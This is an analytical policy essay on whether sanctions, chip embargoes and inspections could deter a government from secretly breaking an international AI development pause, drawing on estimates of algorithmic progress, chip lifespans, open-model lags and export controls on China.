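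Plan A may be more likely to fail for political reasons. A contributor to the scenario writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint AI regulatory regime, which both governments would have to want. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's writers individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy requires. The Iran deal supports this worry, because the party that ended it did so openly.

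### Measurements that would narrow the range

Gan's results run from no agreement to one that lasts more than two and a half years. Better information about a few quantities would narrow that range considerably, and governments could start collecting some of it before they sign an agreement.

Gan inferred from the assumed catch-up time that 81 per cent of a follower's progress comes from copying, but nobody has measured this share directly. Lowering it to 41 per cent moves the last workable month from 18.9 to 2.5. Researchers could estimate the share by comparing how quickly other developers match a result when the leader publishes its methods and when it keeps them secret. An accurate count of each country's chips would also help, because the number of chips limits how much research a follower can do on its own.

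Governments could measure the detection delay by trying to hide data centres from their own inspectors. Suppose a government hid 20 test clusters and gave a team the powers that inspectors would have under a treaty. If the team found seven within 8.6 months, the follower's catch-up time in month 12, that would be just enough for deterrence on Gan's payoffs. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, the team would have to find about 18 in that time. Twenty trials would give only a rough answer, because finding seven is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 57 per cent. The test would also cover only the government's own methods of concealment, and a rival's might be better.

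The same exercises would show what monitoring costs, which has one of the largest effects on Gan's dates. Inspectors could try chip counts and audits at a few willing data centres to see whether the cost is closer to half of what Gan assumes, which allows almost 32 months, or to double, which allows none.

Rehearsals could measure how long officials take to decide what to do when given realistic evidence of a breakout, and how long a laboratory takes to restart a large training run after months without one. A total response time of four months rather than two weeks would matter a great deal, because even one month of delay shortens the agreement considerably.

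The hardest quantity to measure is how long a lead a violator would need to gain a decisive advantage. Between equal rivals, Gan's pause never begins if a six-month lead is enough, and lasts almost 23 months if the violator needs 18 months. The lead needed depends on what a government could do with better AI during that time, which neither inspections nor rehearsals would reveal.

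## Whether an AI capability gain outlasts sanctions

A penalty that arrives after a breakout has to outweigh whatever advantage the violator still has by then. North Korea's bombs have kept their value through two decades of sanctions because a warhead built years ago still deters invasion. An AI lead may lose its value sooner, because the best model of one year is often unremarkable the next, and the chips that run it wear out. The prospect of late punishment can deter a violator if the gain fades while sanctions continue, but probably not if the gain lasts or makes the sanctions easier to bear.

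### What a violator keeps and what it must keep buying

Nobody can take back a finished model once the violator has copied and hidden its weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Similarly, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. Research insights are just as hard to take back, since a new training method may fit on a few pages and the people who devised it remember it.

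A government needs chips to use a model. Holding one copy of a trillion-weight model in memory takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Running thousands of copies to do research or probe foreign networks takes far more chips, and training a better model takes more still.

| What the violator has | Can others take it away? | What sanctions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, once it has copied them | Nothing directly |
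| Research insights | No | Nothing directly |
| Chips | Only by seizure or attack | Cut off replacements, spare parts and rented cloud computing |
| Electricity | Only by attack | Little, if the country generates its own |
| Researchers | No, but they may leave | Limit collaboration, or offer jobs abroad |

Sanctions on researchers could easily backfire. MIRI's draft agreement lists visa bans among its milder measures, but a ban would keep a violator's best people at home. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), guesses that higher pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Letting a violator's researchers emigrate might therefore harm it more than denying them visas.

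Chips are the most promising target for sanctions because so few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Together, those three countries could cut off China. Cutting off the United States would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to act against the country that protects them, so an American violator would be nearly immune to chip sanctions.

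### The falling cost of a given capability

A chip embargo, like a limit on training, weakens each year because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Ho, who reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the reduction at about tenfold a year. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, and says his answer might change from day to day. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, found faster gains than earlier work but broadly agrees with it.

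How long an embargo would hold a violator back depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *a* each year, an embargo that leaves a violator with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have delays it by 12 × log 10 / log *a* months.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Delay from a tenfold shortage | Delay from a hundredfold shortage |
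|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 80 months |
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50 | 7 months | 14 months |

The range of estimates therefore includes both an embargo that sets the violator back more than three years and one that sets it back seven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate above the top of Ho's range, at which the compute needed would halve every two months. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, many of which belong to followers.

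Ho thinks that most of the measured gains may come from better data, including data that developers generate with stronger models. A violator whose secret model is ahead of everyone else's has no stronger model to generate data with, so its costs may fall more slowly than the catch-up figures suggest.

A violator with very few chips would also gain less from better algorithms. By one earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, or about 1.5 times a year. But their experiments used very little compute by current standards. A state with a tenth of a leading company's compute still operates at a large scale, where the bigger gains apply.

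The same trend helps everyone else reproduce what the violator did. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the time of the breakout would take 10²⁴ two years later. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so other countries could then match the violator's model without exceeding the limit.

### How long an embargoed stock of chips lasts

Investors have argued about how long AI chips last because companies spread the chips' cost over several years. Critics of the industry's accounting estimate two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), experts say a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years and do lighter work for several years after that.

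Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than the work it does can earn. A government under embargo cannot buy better chips and may not care about profit, so it would keep running chips that a company would scrap. How long it could do so depends on how fast the chips break, and the evidence on that is poor.

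*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that chips fail at a rate of 0.3 a year, based on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average, though replacements fitted later lasted longer. AFP cites a Meta study that found 9 per cent of chips failing each year. Sean Goedecke, who collected evidence that chips last longer, quotes an anonymous claim that fewer than 20 per cent of the chips in an academic cluster had failed after six years. He also notes that Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server built on the A100, a chip from 2020.

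| Evidence | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, 0.3 a year | 41% | 22% |
| Meta, 9% a year | 75% | 62% |
| Academic cluster, under 20% in six years | At least 89% | At least 83% |

Titan's chips date from 2012, and not every failure destroys a chip, so the second row is probably closer to the truth than the first. An embargoed state would also have to hold some chips in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects, from two and a half years of error records from an academic system, that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more chips than the work requires.

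According to an Alpine Macro research note reported by Fortune (2025), newer software can make an A100 chip two to three times faster than it was at first, and using more chips can often make up for their age when running a model. A reasonable estimate is that an embargoed stock of chips stays competitive for training the most advanced models for two or three years, and useful for running existing ones for at least five.

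Suppose a violator starts with as many chips as its rival and loses 9 per cent of them a year. If the rival doubles its compute every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the violator has about a twentieth of the rival's compute after two years. But if software improves tenfold a year, the violator's remaining chips can do about 80 times as much as its full stock could at the start. The embargo leaves the violator far behind its rival but more capable than when it cheated. How much that hurts depends on whether the violator wanted to be ahead or only wanted the capability.

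A careful violator would also stockpile chips before breaking the treaty, much as Iklé expected cheats to stockpile goods before an embargo. Aarne and Petrie list stockpiling lawful, unrestricted chips as one way to defeat an AI agreement.

### What the export controls on China slowed

The export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 are the nearest thing to AI sanctions. They covered the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making chips, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Unlike a late penalty for a violation, the controls were meant to hold China back in advance, and China had broken no agreement.

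The export controls also had gaps. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and the US banned a year later. Ho notes that Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services abroad.

Chinese companies are short of compute. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Export controls cannot explain all of that difference, because Anthropic also had much more money to spend. Ho cites the controls and China's lag in making its own chips as reasons the gap between American and Chinese AI may soon widen. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and he thinks China is unlikely to close much of the gap in the next two to three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has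 said the gap may already be widening.

The controls have had much less visible effect on what Chinese models can do. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch's index of general ability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Based on Epoch's figures, Kimi took about a tenth as much compute to train, although Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. One pair of models is weak evidence, but a delay of about six months with a tenth of the compute fits the highest estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability is falling.

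Ho doubts that compute-poor companies manage this by inventing better methods, since companies with more compute have at least as much talent and can run more experiments. He gives more weight to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model, Claude. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a company needs several times over, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

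The controls also did not keep Chinese models from finding customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese. OpenRouter is a small and unrepresentative part of the market, as Ho points out. But Axios' explanation, that most corporate work does not need the smartest model, is plausible. A country that falls a year behind the frontier under sanctions can still use AI for most of its economy.

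The full effect of the controls is uncertain because nobody knows where Chinese AI would be without them. The partial embargo has probably helped keep China from taking the lead, but it has not kept China from reaching the frontier of a few months before. As a punishment, a lag of a few months would hurt a government that wanted to dominate its rivals far more than one that wanted a capability for its own use.

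### How soon rivals catch up

Most evidence on how fast a lead shrinks compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Their earlier study, covering 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of about three months.

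AISI tested two Chinese open models on cyberattacks and reported in July 2026 that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The shorter lag comes from tests of separate skills, such as finding a software flaw, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, where AISI had fewer tests and trusts the comparison less.

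| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model released six months earlier, in December 2025. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, whose cyber tests differ from AISI's, so the two results are not evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

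These estimates of the lag may be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them to public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn a four-month lag into one of nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that Epoch and CAISI both run models in simple standard set-ups rather than in the software the models were trained to use. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. They say nobody used DeepSeek's January 2025 model for those tasks.

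If sanctions took a year to have an effect, even an eight-month lead would be mostly gone by then, along with much of the reason to cheat. But a secret state project's lead could last longer than a company's.

Companies sell access to their models, so rivals can distil them within weeks of release. A government that keeps its model to itself gives rivals nothing to distil, and its researchers do not change jobs or publish papers. Rivals would have to rediscover the methods, perhaps with help from spies. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945, even though Soviet agents had supplied detailed information about the American design.

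Even if a violator kept its methods secret, detection would tell others that the result was possible. Ho describes this as a "four minute mile" effect, in which one success persuades others to try to repeat it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released similar models within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. In both cases, though, rivals could examine what the system produced.

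Companies catch up with a leader because they keep developing their own models, but under an agreement that halts development, the other parties' models would stay where they were. A violator's advantage would last as long as the others complied, even if they imposed sanctions. To close the gap, they would have to resume development, which would end the agreement at least in part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably take a couple of years. These figures also give a rough idea of how long a violator's lead might last if the others resumed development. Governments that feared a race too much to resume would have to rely on sanctions while the violator kept its lead.

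### Whether a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If a breakout produced one, later sanctions would be pointless because the violator could resist them. The argument for this possibility is that AI systems would take over AI research and each improvement would make them better at producing the next, so a lead of a few months would grow. The leader would then turn its better AI into military or economic power before anyone caught up.

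Ho explains the first step with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research they can do. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and a violator whose first doubling took three months would need almost ten months for its fifth. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and the fifth would take under two months. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

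Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks some are too low because they assume slow software progress. Others may be too high because they ignore evidence that some innovations are useful only with large amounts of compute. If compute is the bottleneck, an embargo would slow a violator's research even after AI had taken it over. If it is not, the violator could pull ahead using the chips it already had. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* cites a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for another possible limit, which is that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

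Turning a lead in AI into power is a separate step, and even people who take the danger seriously admit that it is uncertain. Barnett and Scher list it among the difficult challenges for an American project to dominate AI, and treat how to do it as an open research question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that AI will change economies only as fast as organisations can adapt to it, which takes years or decades. A technical lead also does not necessarily bring obedience. During the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe.

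That comparison is not conclusive, because the United States had few bombs at first and was unwilling to start another war, and because a bomb does not help design the next one, as an AI system that does research might. But it shows that a four-year monopoly, much longer than any AI lead measured so far, need not be decisive.

A violator could escape punishment with much less than world domination. It only has to make sanctions hurt the other parties more than they are willing to bear. Cyberattacks are the most obvious way to do this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 each. A country with a much better model might threaten its opponents' banks or power grids, or steal what sanctions deny it. North Korea already pays for part of its weapons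 programme with stolen cryptocurrency, according to United Nations investigators.

Those thefts have reduced the harm from sanctions without eliminating it. The governments imposing sanctions would also have good AI systems, which they could use to find and fix security flaws. Cyber power seems more likely to lower the penalty than remove it, unless the violator is so far ahead that its opponents cannot defend themselves.

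### A fading gain against a late penalty

Suppose a violator finishes its project, and the capability is worth 50 to it in the first six months. Rivals then resume development, so the capability's value halves every six months, to 25, 12.5 and so on. The total gain is 100, as in the earlier examples. The others have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the violation, but their sanctions take effect only a year after the project is finished and then reduce the violator's gain by 20 every six months.

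By the time sanctions begin, the violator has received 75 of its total gain of 100, but it can still lose overall. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18 per half-year, which adds up to more than the gain after about 5.6 half-years, or just under three years. Sanctions by then total 111, the threshold for late detection, before the 0.9 multiplier is applied. A violator therefore has reason to cheat if it expects sanctions to lapse after two years, but not if it expects them to last three.

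The required duration rises quickly if the gain fades more slowly.

| The gain halves every | Total gain | Sanctions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 | 2.8 years |
| 12 months | 171 | 4.7 years |
| 24 months | 314 | 8.7 years |
| Never | Unlimited | No length is enough |

Governments have fairly often kept up sanctions for three years, but much less often for nine. The prospect of nine years of sanctions deters a violator only if it believes, before it starts, that they will last that long.

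When sanctions begin matters less than how long they last. If the violator weights all years equally, starting later changes nothing. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the figure in the first row of the table rises from 2.8 to 3.4 years. Delaying the start from one year after the breakout to three raises it to 4.4 years. A late start is dangerous mainly because the other governments may lose interest in the meantime, as the United States did with Pakistan.

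An embargo on chips can also make the gain fade faster, so it works partly by denial. In the third row, if the embargo makes the remaining gain halve every year instead of every two years, the sanctions need to last 6.2 years instead of 8.7. In the first row, three-quarters of the gain is gone before the embargo begins, so there is little left for it to remove.

The hardest case is a gain that fades only in part. Suppose that four-fifths of the original 50 halves every six months but the remaining 10 lasts, perhaps because the model helps the government monitor its own citizens, which it can do just as well after rivals have better models. Sanctions would then take 6.25 years to match the gain, and the other parties could never lift them without making the violation worthwhile in the long run. If the lasting part is worth more than 18 every six months, these sanctions cannot deter the violation,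 however long they last.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Comparing two teams could show both how much a follower copies and how well secrecy protects a lead. One team would try to reproduce a result knowing only the model's scores, while the other could also use the model. The difference between their times would show how much of the usual four to seven months depends on distillation.

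Experiments could also show whether compute limits AI research. In November 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote that the debate over runaway software progress needed such experiments because the existing data were so unreliable. A laboratory could give similar teams, human or AI, very different amounts of compute and measure how quickly each improved its algorithms. If a team with a tenth of another's chips progressed almost as fast, an embargo would do little to stop a violator from extending its lead.

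Chip lifetimes are easier to determine, because the companies that run the largest data centres already have the records. Google has said it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. If it published how many chips of each generation had failed and how many it had retired to make room for better ones, those figures would replace most of the guesswork.

China's progress in AI will provide evidence of how severe a penalty a chip embargo is. If American companies' new data centres reduce Chinese developers' compute from a tenth of the American total to a thirtieth, and Chinese models still lag by only about six months, then an embargo is a weak penalty. A lag of two years would suggest that it is a strong one. Either result would need careful interpretation, because Chinese developers might keep pace by distilling American models, which a country under full sanctions might not be able to do.

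It is harder to find out how much of the gain would last, because that depends on what the violator wants the capability for. A government seeking a military lead would lose most of the benefit when its rivals caught up. A government that wanted a surveillance tool, or a cyber weapon good enough to discourage attack, might be satisfied with a model that others had surpassed long ago.
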